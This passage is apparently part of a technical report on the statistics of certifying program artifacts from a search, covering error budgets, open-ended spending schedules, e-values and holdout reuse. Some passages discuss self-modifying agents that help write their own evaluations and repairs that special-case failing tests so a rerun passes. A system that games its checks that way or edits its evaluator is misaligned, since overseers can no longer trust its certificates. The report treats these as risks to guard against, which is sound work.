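If two artifacts handle 90% and 10% of the traffic and the total tolerance is 1%, the formula gives the first a tolerance of 0.83% and the second 2.5%. They contribute 0.75 and 0.25 percentage points to the overall violation rate. Each of the two certificates receives half of the 5% error budget, so c is ln(40), or 3.69. The approximation then gives a total of about 590 tests, compared with 738 if both tolerances are 1%. The exact formula gives 587 and 736.

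Giving both artifacts equal contributions of 0.5% would require about 738 tests in total, the same as giving them equal tolerances. The first artifact would need a tolerance of 0.56%, and the second could have 5%. The best division lies between equal contributions and equal tolerances.

The calculation assumes that every test costs the same. If a test of artifact j costs c_j, the total cost is lowest when the tolerances are proportional to √(c_j/w_j). An artifact whose outputs need an expert's check, at 100 times the cost of an automatic check, would get ten times the tolerance of an automatically checked artifact with the same traffic.

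The most efficient division can be unfair to some users. In the example, customers whose requests go to the smaller artifact could face a violation rate three times as high as other customers do. The overall guarantee also depends on the traffic forecast. If the shares changed to 50% each, the same certificates would support an overall limit of only 1.67%. Equal tolerances of 1% would still guarantee an overall limit of 1%, as long as the mix of inputs each artifact receives stayed the same.

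*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an error tolerance among a sequence of language models, each of which either answers a question or passes it to the next. Suppose one model answers 10 out of 100 questions and gets two wrong. Its error rate on those 10 questions is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. At most one model answers each question, so these contributions add up exactly to that share. The method tests each model's contribution against its own budget, which also shows which model is responsible when the system fails a check. The guarantee limits the average risk over repeated calibrations, but it does not provide a stated confidence that the particular system in use stays within the limit.

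### Artifacts that run in a chain

The calculation changes when every request passes through all the artifacts, for example when one program extracts data from an invoice and the next approves the payment. The request fails if any artifact violates its specification. By the union bound, the overall violation rate is at most the sum of the artifacts' rates, not weighted by traffic. If tests take the same effort for every artifact, equal tolerances minimise the total number of tests.

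Two chained artifacts with a total tolerance of 1% therefore each get 0.5% and need 736 tests. Ten each get 0.1% and need 5,296 tests, partly because the error budget also has to cover ten certificates. A later artifact's certificate applies only to the inputs that artifact receives from the earlier ones. Replacing an early artifact can change those inputs and invalidate the later certificates, even if the later artifacts stay the same.

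Li shows that a stronger condition gives a slightly lower limit. If each artifact meets its tolerance ε_j on the requests that every earlier artifact handled correctly, the overall violation rate is at most 1 − Π(1 − ε_j). For two artifacts with tolerances of 0.5%, this limit is 0.9975% instead of 1%, so the stronger condition makes little practical difference at low violation rates.

Overlap between failures can matter more. In Li's example, two stages each fail on 5% of requests, with a correlation of 0.298 between their failures. The chain fails on 8.3% of requests, compared with 9.75% if the failures were independent. The same overlap would raise the failure rate of a backup system that fails only when both parts fail from 0.25% to 1.67%.

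An operator who measures the overlaps between pairs of artifacts can subtract some of them from the sum of the rates. Li uses a valid limit that subtracts only enough overlaps to connect all the artifacts in a tree. If three artifacts each fail on the same 1% of requests, the limit subtracts two overlaps of 1% from the sum of 3%, which gives the correct rate of 1%. Subtracting every overlap works for two artifacts, but with these three it would give zero.

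If the operator can freeze the complete system and observe its final results, it is simpler to test the system as one artifact. This takes 299 clean tests for a 1% tolerance, whether the artifacts share the traffic or run in a chain. Li likewise recommends auditing the combined failure directly when all the stages are available together. Separate certificates are mainly useful when different teams supply the artifacts or when the operator expects to replace them one at a time.

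## Spending the error budget when the search has no fixed length

Some searches run until they find a working program or the money runs out, so nobody knows K at the start. The operator can't split δ equally, because each share would be zero if the number of candidates were unlimited. An operator who guesses that K will be 100, plans 757 tests for each candidate, and then tries 1,000 candidates has allowed a familywise risk of up to 50%.

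### A schedule of shrinking shares

The solution is to fix an infinite list of shares that sum to at most δ. One such schedule gives the k-th certification attempt an error level of

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first m shares sum to δ[1 − 1/(m + 1)], which is always below δ. With a budget of 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. This is Bonferroni with unequal shares, except that the shares belong to positions in the sequence instead of particular artifacts. The k-th attempt needs

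n_k ≥ ln(k(k + 1)/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)) clean tests.

For the 1,000th attempt, k(k + 1)/δ is 20,020,000. Its logarithm is 16.812, and dividing by 0.01005 gives 1,672.8, so the attempt needs 1,673 clean tests. An operator who knew in advance that K was 1,000 would have needed only 986. Under this schedule, the k-th attempt needs about as many tests as each candidate in a list of known length k², so a list of a million candidates would also require 1,673 tests per candidate.

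When the shares shrink more slowly, late attempts need fewer clean tests. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) uses shares proportional to 1/[(k + 1) ln²(k + 1)] by default. The table compares the number of clean tests needed in the running example.

| Attempt k | K = k, known in advance | Shares δ/[k(k + 1)] | Slower schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 368 | 369 |
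| 10 | 528 | 766 | 785 |
| 100 | 757 | 1,216 | 1,136 |
| 1,000 | 986 | 1,673 | 1,445 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,673 | 3,048 | 2,270 |

An operator who knows a maximum K but hopes to finish early can make the kth attempt's share proportional to 1/k and end the shares at attempt K. With a maximum of 1,000, the first attempt needs 499 tests and the last needs 1,186. The first 133 attempts need no more than the 986 tests that equal shares would require for each attempt.

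### When candidates depend on earlier results

In most searches, the program tried at attempt k depends on the results of earlier attempts. The schedule still works if each attempt's test is valid given everything that came before. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) proves this for systems that modify themselves. A Gödel machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, changes its own program only after formally proving that the change is useful. The statistical version accepts a change that passes a test on sampled data.

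In the terms used here, let G_k be the full history before the tests of attempt k, including the chosen candidate and its level α_k. The theorem has two conditions:

- Whenever candidate k is bad, P(candidate k passes, given G_k) ≤ α_k.
- The levels α_1, α_2, … sum to at most δ, whatever happens in the search.

The probability that the search ever accepts a bad candidate is then at most δ. The proof takes three steps:

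1. Given the history G_k, the candidate is fixed. If it is good, accepting it is not an error. If it is bad, it passes with probability at most α_k.
2. Averaging over all possible histories, the probability of a false acceptance at attempt k is at most the average of α_k.
3. By the union bound, the probability of any false acceptance is at most the average of α_1 + α_2 + …, which is at most δ.

The attempts need not be independent, and the proposer can use earlier results in any way. In Wu and colleagues' own setting, a candidate is bad if it does not improve on the current version. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change is an improvement, provided the measure of quality stays the same. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will find any improvements.

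The first condition is the hard one to meet. A compiler can meet it by freezing the candidate and then drawing fresh test inputs. It generally can't reuse inputs whose results have already influenced the proposer. An exception, described earlier, is a search that receives only a pass or fail result for each candidate and stops at the first pass.

If the compiler again drops each candidate at its first violation, 999 candidates that each fail on 5% of inputs use only about 20,000 fresh tests in total. The 1,000th candidate then takes its 1,673 tests.

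Wu and colleagues also prove that fresh random draws from a fixed pool of inputs meet the condition, even if the same input is drawn more than once. The certificate then covers only the violation rate on that pool, so a lookup table of the pool would qualify for one.

The condition is harder to defend when a system produces its own tests. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds the same kind of acceptance rule into an agent that generates its own data and helps write its own evaluations. Whether the guarantees hold in that setting remains an open conjecture in the paper.

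### Keeping the accounts

The theorem counts attempts, so its guarantee depends on honest records. Wu and colleagues' protocol amounts to these rules:

1. Freeze the candidate, the scoring rule and the sampling method before testing.
2. Number each certification attempt and reserve its share of the budget before seeing any of its results.
3. Count failed and interrupted attempts.
4. Never reset the numbering after a restart.
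5. If several candidates from one round go forward, give each its own attempt or use a valid joint test.
6. Keep the evaluator, the certification data and the accounts where no candidate can change them.

Suppose an operator breaks the third rule by taking back the share of every failed attempt. Each attempt then runs at the first level, 2.5%. If every candidate has a violation rate just above 1% and the results are independent, 100 attempts produce a false certificate about 92% of the time. Restarting the count after every ten attempts is less harmful, but 20 such restarts still bring the risk to about 60%.

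Proposals that never reach certification use none of the error budget. A search can generate a million programs, discard most of them using other data and send only ten to certification, in which case the tenth needs 766 clean tests.

### E-values and stopping at any time

The attempts so far had a fixed number of tests. An operator may prefer to watch the results and stop when the evidence is strong enough, but the guarantees of ordinary tests don't hold when they are used this way. Suppose the operator plans to pass an artifact if it has no violations in 299 tests, but sees one and extends the run to 473 tests, the length at which a fixed-length test can pass with one violation. Either rule alone would pass an artifact with a 1% violation rate slightly less than 5% of the time, but the combination passes it 7.6% of the time.

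E-values avoid this problem. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) defines an e-value as a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. Here the hypothesis is that the artifact is bad. An e-value is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis, at odds that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running e-value, E_1, E_2 and so on, whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, meaning any time chosen using only the results so far.

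Ville's inequality limits the probability that the e-process of a bad artifact ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. It follows from the definition:

1. Let the gambler stop when the money first reaches 1/δ, or after N tests if that has not happened.
2. The expected amount at that point is at most 1.
3. Let P_N be the probability of reaching 1/δ within N tests. The gambler then has at least 1/δ, and otherwise at least zero, so the expected amount is at least P_N/δ.
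4. Therefore P_N/δ ≤ 1, and P_N ≤ δ. This holds for every N, so it also holds without a time limit.

An operator can therefore check the e-process after every test and issue a certificate as soon as it reaches 1/δ, which is 20 in the running example.

For a stream of tests without violations, the natural bet is to multiply the money by 1/(1 − ε) after each clean test and lose everything at the first violation. If the artifact's violation rate p is above ε, the expected multiplier is (1 − p)/(1 − ε), which is below 1, so this is a valid e-process. After n clean tests, its value is

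E_n = (1 − ε)^(−n).

This reaches 1/δ exactly when (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, so the operator again needs 299 clean tests. Checking after every test requires no extra tests here, because only one possible record leads to a certificate. In the k-th attempt of an open-ended search, the threshold becomes 1/α_k, or k(k + 1)/δ, which is 40 for the first attempt and 20,020,000 for the 1,000th.

A gambler can recover from violations by betting more cautiously, for example that the violation rate is 0.1% instead of 1%. A clean test then multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, and a violation divides it by ten. The operator needs 332 clean tests if there is no violation and 586 if there is one, but can keep testing without having planned for either case. A fixed-length plan that allows one violation needs only 473 tests in total. Hartog and Lei similarly warn that the best e-values can be much less powerful than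 the best p-values when the sample size is fixed in advance.

### Paying for the rank of a candidate

If the error budget covers every program in a language, a search can reuse its tests freely, but the number of tests it needs depends on the size of the language. If each candidate is judged only on tests made after it was proposed, the size of the language no longer matters. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a paper about how language models work internally.

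They wanted to certify claims that a small set of a model's attention heads, components that pass information between words, carries the information needed for a task. To test a set, they replaced its activity with activity recorded on a different prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. Some of the classes contained up to 10^26 sets, far too many to list. Their procedure works as follows:

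1. When the search proposes its j-th candidate, the candidate receives a fixed weight ω_j, such as 1/[j(j + 1)]. The weights sum to at most 1.
2. The candidate's e-process E_j starts at 1 and uses only tests made after the proposal.
3. The total evidence is 1 + Σ ω_j(E_j − 1), summed over the candidates proposed so far.
4. When the total reaches 1/δ, the procedure certifies that some candidate in the class meets the standard.

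If no candidate in the class meets the standard, no E_j can grow on average, so the total can't either. The total starts at 1 and never becomes negative, because the weights sum to at most 1. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of a false claim to δ. The search may use any method and any earlier results, but it must not have access to the inputs of future tests.

For clean records, the weight 1/[j(j + 1)] gives the same numbers as the schedule above. The 1,000th candidate needs at most 1,673 clean tests, whether the class has a thousand members or 10^26. Equal weights over 10^26 members would require 6,255 clean tests for any candidate. Equal weights require fewer tests only if the search takes more than about 10^13 proposals to find a good candidate.

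He, Wu and colleagues certified 220 of 223 such claims in seven language models. Equal weights would have needed a median of 3.4 times as many tests, and more than ten times as many for 16 of the claims.

The total can reach 1/δ through the combined evidence of several candidates, so it does not show which one is good. Before shipping a program, an operator should require its own weighted evidence, ω_j E_j, to reach 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, a bad candidate reaches this threshold with probability at most ω_j δ, and these probabilities sum to at most δ.

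### Online familywise control

Statisticians call this problem online multiple testing. Hypotheses arrive one at a time, and the tester must decide on each before the next arrives. Tian and Ramdas aim to limit the probability of even one false discovery in the whole sequence. They give the example of a project to breed 20,000 strains of mice, each with one gene disabled, and test them over about ten years.

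The basic method, Alpha-Spending, is the schedule described above, and it is valid however the results depend on each other. Online versions of the Šidák correction and the fallback procedure are at least as powerful, but *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), a review, describes the gains as usually minor. The fallback version helps mainly when the good candidates come first, which is unlikely in a search that improves over time.

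Tian and Ramdas point out that a fixed schedule wastes some of its budget on good artifacts, which cannot receive a false certificate, and a full share on each artifact far above the tolerance, which has almost no chance of passing. Their method, ADDIS-Spending, deducts from the budget only when a p-value falls in a middle range, by default between 1/4 and 1/2.

A compiler that draws fresh tests for each candidate and stops at the first violation can apply this directly. If the first violation comes after m clean tests, the p-value is 0.99^m, which is in the middle range when m is between 69 and 137. Candidates that fail earlier or later, or that pass, don't count against the error budget. In exchange, each attempt gets a quarter of the usual level, or δ/[4t(t + 1)] after t − 1 candidates have counted against the budget.

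The method is valid because a bad candidate's chance of passing is at most δ/[t(t + 1)] times its chance of being charged. The expected number of false certificates is therefore at most the expected sum of δ/[t(t + 1)] over the charged candidates. Each charge increases t by one, so this sum never exceeds δ.

The first attempt needs 505 clean tests instead of 368. But a candidate that fails on 5% of inputs has only a 2.8% chance of landing in the middle range, so after 999 such candidates, only about 28 have used any of the error budget. The 1,000th attempt then needs about 1,110 clean tests instead of 1,673.

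*Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) notes that this kind of adaptive spending, unlike a fixed schedule, relies on independent p-values. Testing each candidate on fresh inputs is enough for the compiler's version, but testing all candidates on the same inputs is not. Tian and Ramdas also give a version for results that depend only on recent ones. This version makes a pessimistic assumption about those recent results.

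### Shrinking power over long runs

The later an artifact comes in the search, the more tests it must pass to be certified. A flawless artifact will still pass, but a good one that occasionally fails becomes less likely to. An artifact with a violation rate of 0.1% passes 69% of the time on the first attempt in the schedule, 19% on the 1,000th and 5% on the millionth.

Even so, the search can keep issuing certificates. This artifact's chance of passing halves only when k grows about 32-fold, and the chances over all attempts sum to infinity. An endless sequence of such artifacts, each with fresh tests, would therefore produce infinitely many certificates.

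If the operator can run only 1,000 tests per attempt, however, no attempt after the 33rd can earn a certificate, because even 1,000 clean tests would be too weak as evidence. Doubling the limit to 2,000 tests moves the cutoff to roughly the 5,200th attempt.

Wu and colleagues prove that if the test levels α_k sum to at most δ, the search almost surely accepts only finitely many candidates under two conditions. First, the test at attempt k would accept a suitable bad reference candidate with probability at most α_k. Second, no test record is more than C times as likely for the actual candidate as for the reference, with the same C for every attempt. The chance of acceptance at attempt k is then at most Cα_k, even if the candidate is good, so the expected number of acceptances is at most Cδ.

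For clean records of at most 1,000 tests in the running example, C is 0.99^(−1000), or about 23,000. The theorem then allows up to 1,158 acceptances on average, though only 33 are possible. In Wu and colleagues' example, with up to 512 observations that are each +1 or −1, C is 2^512, so the bound is useless as a forecast. Their direct calculations are more informative. They show that, for one small improvement, no valid test with 512 observations could succeed more than 62% of the time at the first attempt, 15% at the tenth or 4% at the fortieth.

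The result does not imply that every system with a lifetime guarantee must stop improving. If the number of tests grows with k, there may be no single C that holds for all attempts, as with the artifact that fails on 0.1% of inputs. Tian and Ramdas find a similar limit when each hypothesis has a single normally distributed measurement. There, if the shares shrink like a power of k, the expected number of true discoveries is finite, even over an infinite sequence of hypotheses.

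Restarting the budget restores power but gives up the lifetime guarantee. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies a compromise for software that regulators allow to update itself. The policy limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. A test's share returns to the budget when the test leaves the window, so the system can keep approving updates. The simulations set the limit at 0.2 bad approvals per window, so ten successive windows could contain two on average.

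A window of infinite length would limit the probability of ever making a bad approval, but the policy would spend its budget without getting any back, which statisticians call "alpha-death". Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without large losses in performance. They suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

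### Bio-creep

A long run can also lower quality even if every certificate is true. Regulators often approve a new drug if it is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the latest approved drug, the small losses can add up, which drug researchers call "bio-creep". A compiler has the same problem if it certifies that each update's violation rate is at most one percentage point above that of the version it replaces. After ten updates, the rate could be ten points higher.

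Feng and colleagues simulated this with a diagnostic model, measuring its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). An update was allowed to be up to five percentage points worse on one measure if it was better on the other. Each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next.

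When a policy compared each update only with the latest approved model, it approved about nine updates on average. Sensitivity fell from 79% to 72%, and specificity fell by almost as much. When Feng and colleagues instead required each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved model, both measures stayed at about 78%. A compiler that certifies every version against the same 1% tolerance avoids this problem because the standard stays the same when the program changes.

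## Searching on one set of tests and certifying on another

If the operator keeps some tests out of the search, the number of tests needed for certification does not grow with the number of candidates the compiler tries. Search data are test inputs whose results may influence which candidates the compiler proposes or chooses. Certification data are inputs kept from the search and used only to decide whether to issue a certificate. The search produces one frozen finalist, which needs 299 clean certification tests in the running example, whether the search tried ten candidates or a billion.

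### Why fresh tests restore the guarantee

The proof is the one-attempt case of the argument for open-ended searches. Given the search data and any random choices the search made, the finalist is one particular artifact, and the certification inputs are still n independent draws from the stated distribution. So a bad finalist passes all n tests with probability at most δ. This bound holds for any search data, so it also holds on average over them.

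The proof does not depend on how the search works. The search may use counterexamples, scores or a lookup table of the search data, although a lookup table would almost certainly fail the fresh tests.

The search can also produce a shortlist for certification. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Certified Task-Conditioned Active Observability*, do this to identify the hidden state of a physical system from sensor readings. Their system uses past readings to narrow the list of possible states, then tests the remaining states on new readings. They prove that a bad shortlist can leave out the right state but cannot raise the risk of accepting a wrong one.

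Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, made this kind of guarantee a design principle for machine learning. They call an algorithm "Seldonian" if it returns an unsafe solution with probability at most δ. The requirement applies to the algorithm as a whole. They show that if an algorithm may return any solution that looks safe at confidence 1 − δ, the risk of returning an unsafe solution can reach δ times the number of possible solutions. Zhang and colleagues credit Seldonian algorithms with separating candidate selection from a safety test and with being able to return no solution.

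In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues used algorithms to adjust insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. Their Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with three to six months of data.

The search and certification inputs have to be independent of each other. If the inputs include many variants of one template, the operator should put all of them on the same side of the split. Otherwise the search can learn a template from 24 variants, and the 25th can appear in the certification data.

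### What each plan costs

Suppose the search has produced 1,000 candidates. The table shows how many fresh inputs each plan needs, in addition to any search data.

| Plan | Error level for each candidate | Fresh inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 1,000 candidates on shared inputs | δ/1,000 | 986 |
| Make up to three attempts, each on its own inputs | δ/3 | 408 to 1,224 |
| Test three finalists on shared inputs | δ/3 | 408 |
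| Test one finalist | δ | 299 |

If the compiler used search data to write the candidates, every plan requires those data, and testing one finalist needs the fewest additional inputs. If the compiler wrote the candidates from the specification alone, testing all 1,000 needs no search data, so testing one finalist saves inputs only if the operator can pick it with fewer than 687 search tests.

Whether that is possible depends on the pool. Suppose 10 candidates are perfect and the other 990 each fail on 5% of inputs, with independent results. After 150 search tests, on average fewer than one of the 990 has passed every test, and a finalist picked at random from the candidates that have is perfect about 96% of the time. The total is 449 inputs, less than half of 986. If the 990 instead each fail on just over 1% of inputs, a similar success rate takes about 750 search tests. The total is then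 about 1,050, so testing all the candidates together uses fewer inputs.

Testing one finalist also makes certification depend on a single artifact passing. An artifact with a violation rate of 0.1% passes 299 tests 74% of the time, but 986 tests only 37% of the time. If the pool contains ten such artifacts with independent results, at least one passes all 986 tests 99% of the time. With three attempts at 408 tests, each using an artifact of this quality, at least one attempt succeeds 96% of the time.

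Finalists can share inputs if the operator chooses them all before seeing any certification results. Separate inputs are necessary when a later attempt uses the results of an earlier one, but three attempts rarely need all 1,224 inputs. An attempt can end at its first violation, and the next attempt can use the inputs it did not reach. An artifact with a violation rate of 1% that fails does so after about 93 tests on average, so two such failures followed by a pass use about 594 inputs.

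Zhang and Xu use a two-stage version of this plan. Their system first tests the state it expects, using part of the error budget, and builds the full list of alternatives only if that test does not confirm it. On 72 simulated tasks, this reduced the average number of sensor readings from 104 to 89 and cut computation to about a fifth. Both versions identified every state correctly.

### After a failed certificate

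After a failed finalist is repaired, rerunning the same tests provides no evidence about whether the repair fixed the whole program or only the inputs that failed. Suppose the artifact fails on 2% of inputs for many unrelated reasons, so the 299 tests expose about six violations. If a programmer adds a special case for each of those six inputs, the artifact passes the rerun, but its violation rate is still about 2%. A deeper repair that fixed the whole program would produce the same test results.

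Zhang and colleagues therefore count a repair as a new attempt, which needs either new data or a sequential plan made in advance. The old certification inputs become search data, and the failures among them are useful counterexamples.

As in any search of unknown length, each attempt also needs its own share of the error budget. *ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026), a method for certifying synthetic datasets, gives the t-th attempt an error level of 6δ/(π²t²). These levels sum to δ over an unlimited number of attempts. In the running example, the first three attempts need 348, 486 and 567 clean tests, compared with 408 each for an operator who commits to stopping after three.

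The operator also needs something to run when no artifact passes. Without a fallback, a failed certificate can mean a missed deadline, which gives the operator a strong reason to bend the rules. Zhang and colleagues keep the current version unchanged. They require an update to be at most slightly worse than the current version, a standard the current version meets by definition. Under a fixed tolerance of 1%, the current version would need its own certificate. For a compiler like AUTO, the obvious fallback is the agent that the program was meant to replace. The agent is slower and more expensive, and possibly nobody has measured its violation rate.

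### One threshold or 125

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same data. The study used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to decide which of a language model's answers to trust. The model solved each problem 32 times. A second model translated the most common answers into Lean statements, and the system tried to prove them.

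An answer without a proof may still be correct, because the translation or the proof search may have failed. The system therefore accepts a proved answer only if three measures are high enough: the share of the 32 solutions whose answers have a well-formed Lean statement, the share whose answers have a proof, and the lead of the proved answer over its strongest unproved rival. Each measure has five possible thresholds, which gives 125 combinations. The goal was to certify, at 95% confidence, that at most 15% of accepted answers are wrong.

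Bourigault and colleagues divided 378 problems into 76 for development, 151 for calibration (certification, in the terms used here) and 151 for a final check. One method tested all 125 combinations on the calibration problems at a level of 0.05/125, or 0.0004 each. The other chose a single combination on the development problems and tested it on the calibration problems at 0.05. They repeated both on 20 random divisions of the problems, with different models as translators:

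| Translator | 125 combinations at 0.0004 | One combination at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | certified in 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The formula for clean records explains the first row. With a tolerance of 15%, a level of 0.0004 requires 49 accepted answers without an error, while a level of 0.05 requires 19. With the weakest translator, the system accepted only about 32 of the 151 problems. In one division, the most permissive combination accepted 35 answers, one of them wrong. The upper bound on its error rate is 25.7% at the 0.0004 level, but would be about 13% at the 0.05 level, which applies to a combination chosen beforehand.

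The comparison slightly favours the second method, because the first made no use of the 76 development problems. Adding them to the calibration set would have raised the number of accepted answers to about 50, but the first method would still have needed an almost perfect record to succeed. The choice of method mattered much less with the 8B prover, which led to proofs for 79% of problems instead of 28%. Because the 20 divisions reuse the same problems, the counts show how much the verdict depends on the division, not how often the methods would succeed on new problems.

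An operator may want to report results for several tolerances. Bourigault and colleagues advise choosing the combination once, calculating one upper bound, and comparing it with each tolerance. Choosing a new combination for each tolerance would bring back the problem of multiple candidates.

### Reusing certification data within limits

Fresh inputs can be expensive, for example if an expert has to check every output. Three methods from two 2015 papers allow the same certification data to be used many times during a search by restricting the information returned to the search.

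Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, built the "reusable holdout" on differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics so that no single record has much effect on them. If the answers barely depend on any one test input, a search cannot use them to fit those particular inputs. For a compiler, their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

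1. The search submits a candidate. The algorithm calculates its violation rate on the search data and on the certification data.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, blurred by random noise, the algorithm returns the rate on the search data. The search learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the rate on the certification data plus random noise and deducts one unit from a budget, B.
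4. When the budget is gone, the algorithm stops answering.

With enough data, all the answers are close to the true violation rates with high probability, until the search has submitted B candidates whose violation rates on the search data are misleading. The required number of inputs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, even if each candidate depends on all the earlier answers.

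The theorem's constants are large, however. For 1,000 candidates, a budget of one, an accuracy of one percentage point and an error probability of 5%, it requires about 173 million inputs. Measuring every candidate on its own fresh inputs to the same accuracy would take about 53 million in total, so reuse saves inputs only beyond roughly 3,000 candidates. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones. Smaller samples may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The budget is also a limitation, because a compiler that fits its programs closely to the search data will often produce misleading rates there, and each one can use up a unit of the budget.

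Their second method, SparseValidate, suits pass-or-fail certificates better. It answers only yes or no and limits how often the rarer answer can occur, so the number of possible histories stays small enough for a union bound. Suppose a search tries up to 1,000 candidates, learns only whether each one passed all the tests, and stops at its r-th pass. Counting the possible histories shows that it can reach at most

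C(1000, 1) + C(1000, 2) + … + C(1000, r)

different candidates. With r = 1 this is 1,000, which gives the familiar 986 tests. A search that stops at its second pass needs 1,604, and one that stops at its fifth needs 3,258. A compiler can therefore keep looking for a faster program after finding one that works, at a moderate price, if it decides in advance how many passes to allow.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, address machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit predictions, see their score on hidden data and adjust their next submission. If a new score beats the contestant's previous best by more than a fixed step, η, their algorithm publishes the new score rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best.

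Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the published score can improve only about 1/η times. The times of these improvements and the new scores determine the whole history, so the union bound has relatively few possible histories to cover. With k submissions and n hidden examples, the published score is, with high probability, within order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best submission's true error rate. If the organiser publishes every score, this gap can grow in proportion to √k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can reduce the gap below order √(log(k)/n), even for submissions fixed in advance.

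Again, the guarantee requires a lot of data. Blum and Hardt's proof needs about 48 million examples for an accuracy of one percentage point after 1,000 submissions, and about 350,000 for five points. The contestant also learns nothing about a submission that fails to improve the score by a full step. Blum and Hardt accept this limited feedback because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can use n examples to accurately score many more than n² submissions that depend on earlier scores.

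Someone with several accounts can collect more information. *The Ladder* suggests giving each team its own record, which assumes that teams don't open extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples that suffices grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A compiler that runs ten parallel searches and shares results between them should therefore keep one record for all ten.

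### Certifying the compiler instead of an artifact

An operator may want to know how often a compiler produces good artifacts. Mahato and Dhungana answer the same question about programs that generate synthetic data, which researchers use in place of private records. One good dataset does not show that its generator is reliable, because someone may have picked it from many attempts.

For a compiler, let g be the probability that a new run produces a good artifact. The operator runs the complete compiler R times, tests all R artifacts on the same n fresh inputs and counts how many pass. The calculation then has three steps:

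1. Given the test inputs, the R results are independent, because the runs are. An exact binomial bound therefore gives a lower limit, L, on the probability that another artifact would pass these tests.
2. Some of that probability comes from bad artifacts that pass by luck. Averaged over possible test sets, this part is at most (1 − ε)^n. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds (1 − ε)^n/α with probability at most α.
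3. Subtracting this allowance gives g ≥ L − (1 − ε)^n/α. The error budget has to cover both α and the error level of the binomial bound.

Dividing by α is necessary because the artifacts share their tests. If every bad artifact fails on the same inputs, they can all pass a test set that happens to contain too few of those inputs. Mahato and Dhungana prove that no smaller allowance is valid if the operator knows only the average.

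Suppose 100 out of 100 artifacts pass and the operator splits the 5% error budget equally. Then L is 96.4%. With 299 tests, the allowance is above 100%, so the result gives no information about the compiler. With 600 tests, g is at least 86.8%, and with 1,000 tests it is at least 96.2%. If only 90 of the 100 artifacts pass 1,000 tests, the lower bound on g is 82%.

A bound of 96.2% applies to the next run, not to the artifact in hand, which may be one of the bad ones. It also does not apply to an artifact that the operator picked from several runs, for example because it was the fastest. Mahato and Dhungana warn that the certificate covers only the randomness that each run draws afresh. If all the runs used the same search data, the certificate applies only to future runs with those data. Changing the language model or the prompt creates a different compiler, which the certificate does not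 cover.

The bound can still help judge a new artifact, because it gives the share of good candidates needed for the Bayesian calculation. If g is at least 96.2% and good artifacts always pass, a new artifact that passes 299 fresh tests of its own has at most a 0.2% probability of being bad.

Most compilers handle many specifications, each with its own tests, so the operator can draw 100 specifications at random from those the compiler will receive and test each artifact on its own 299 inputs. The results are independent, so the allowance no longer has to be divided by α, and the binomial bound can use the whole 5%. If all 100 artifacts pass, at least 96.9% of the compiler's output is good. This is an average over specifications, and the compiler may still fail almost every time on a few hard ones.

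## What simulations and controlled experiments show

In a simulation, the researcher sets the true quality of every candidate and can therefore count the false certificates. The guarantees described so far are already proven, but they are only upper limits on the risk. Simulations show how close a search's actual risk comes to those limits, how many good artifacts the protection rejects, and how many extra tests it requires.

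### Searches over a fixed list

Zhang and colleagues simulated candidate model updates that each lowered the average score by 0.0205, slightly more than the 0.02 allowed. Each candidate had its own 2,048 test results. Mahato and Dhungana simulated a choice among 20 synthetic datasets, each of which failed at least one of three requirements, and repeated the simulation 5,000 times. The table shows how often each rule issued a false certificate.

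| Rule | 20 bad candidates (Mahato and Dhungana) | 100 bad candidates (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Test each candidate at 5% | 44.0% | 97.5% |
| Pick the best candidate and test it on the same data | 43.46% | not simulated |
| Pick one candidate and test it on fresh data | 3.08% | within 5% |
| Test in a fixed order, stopping at the first failure | not simulated | within 5% |
| Correct for the whole list | 1.94% (Holm) | 3.0% (Bonferroni) |

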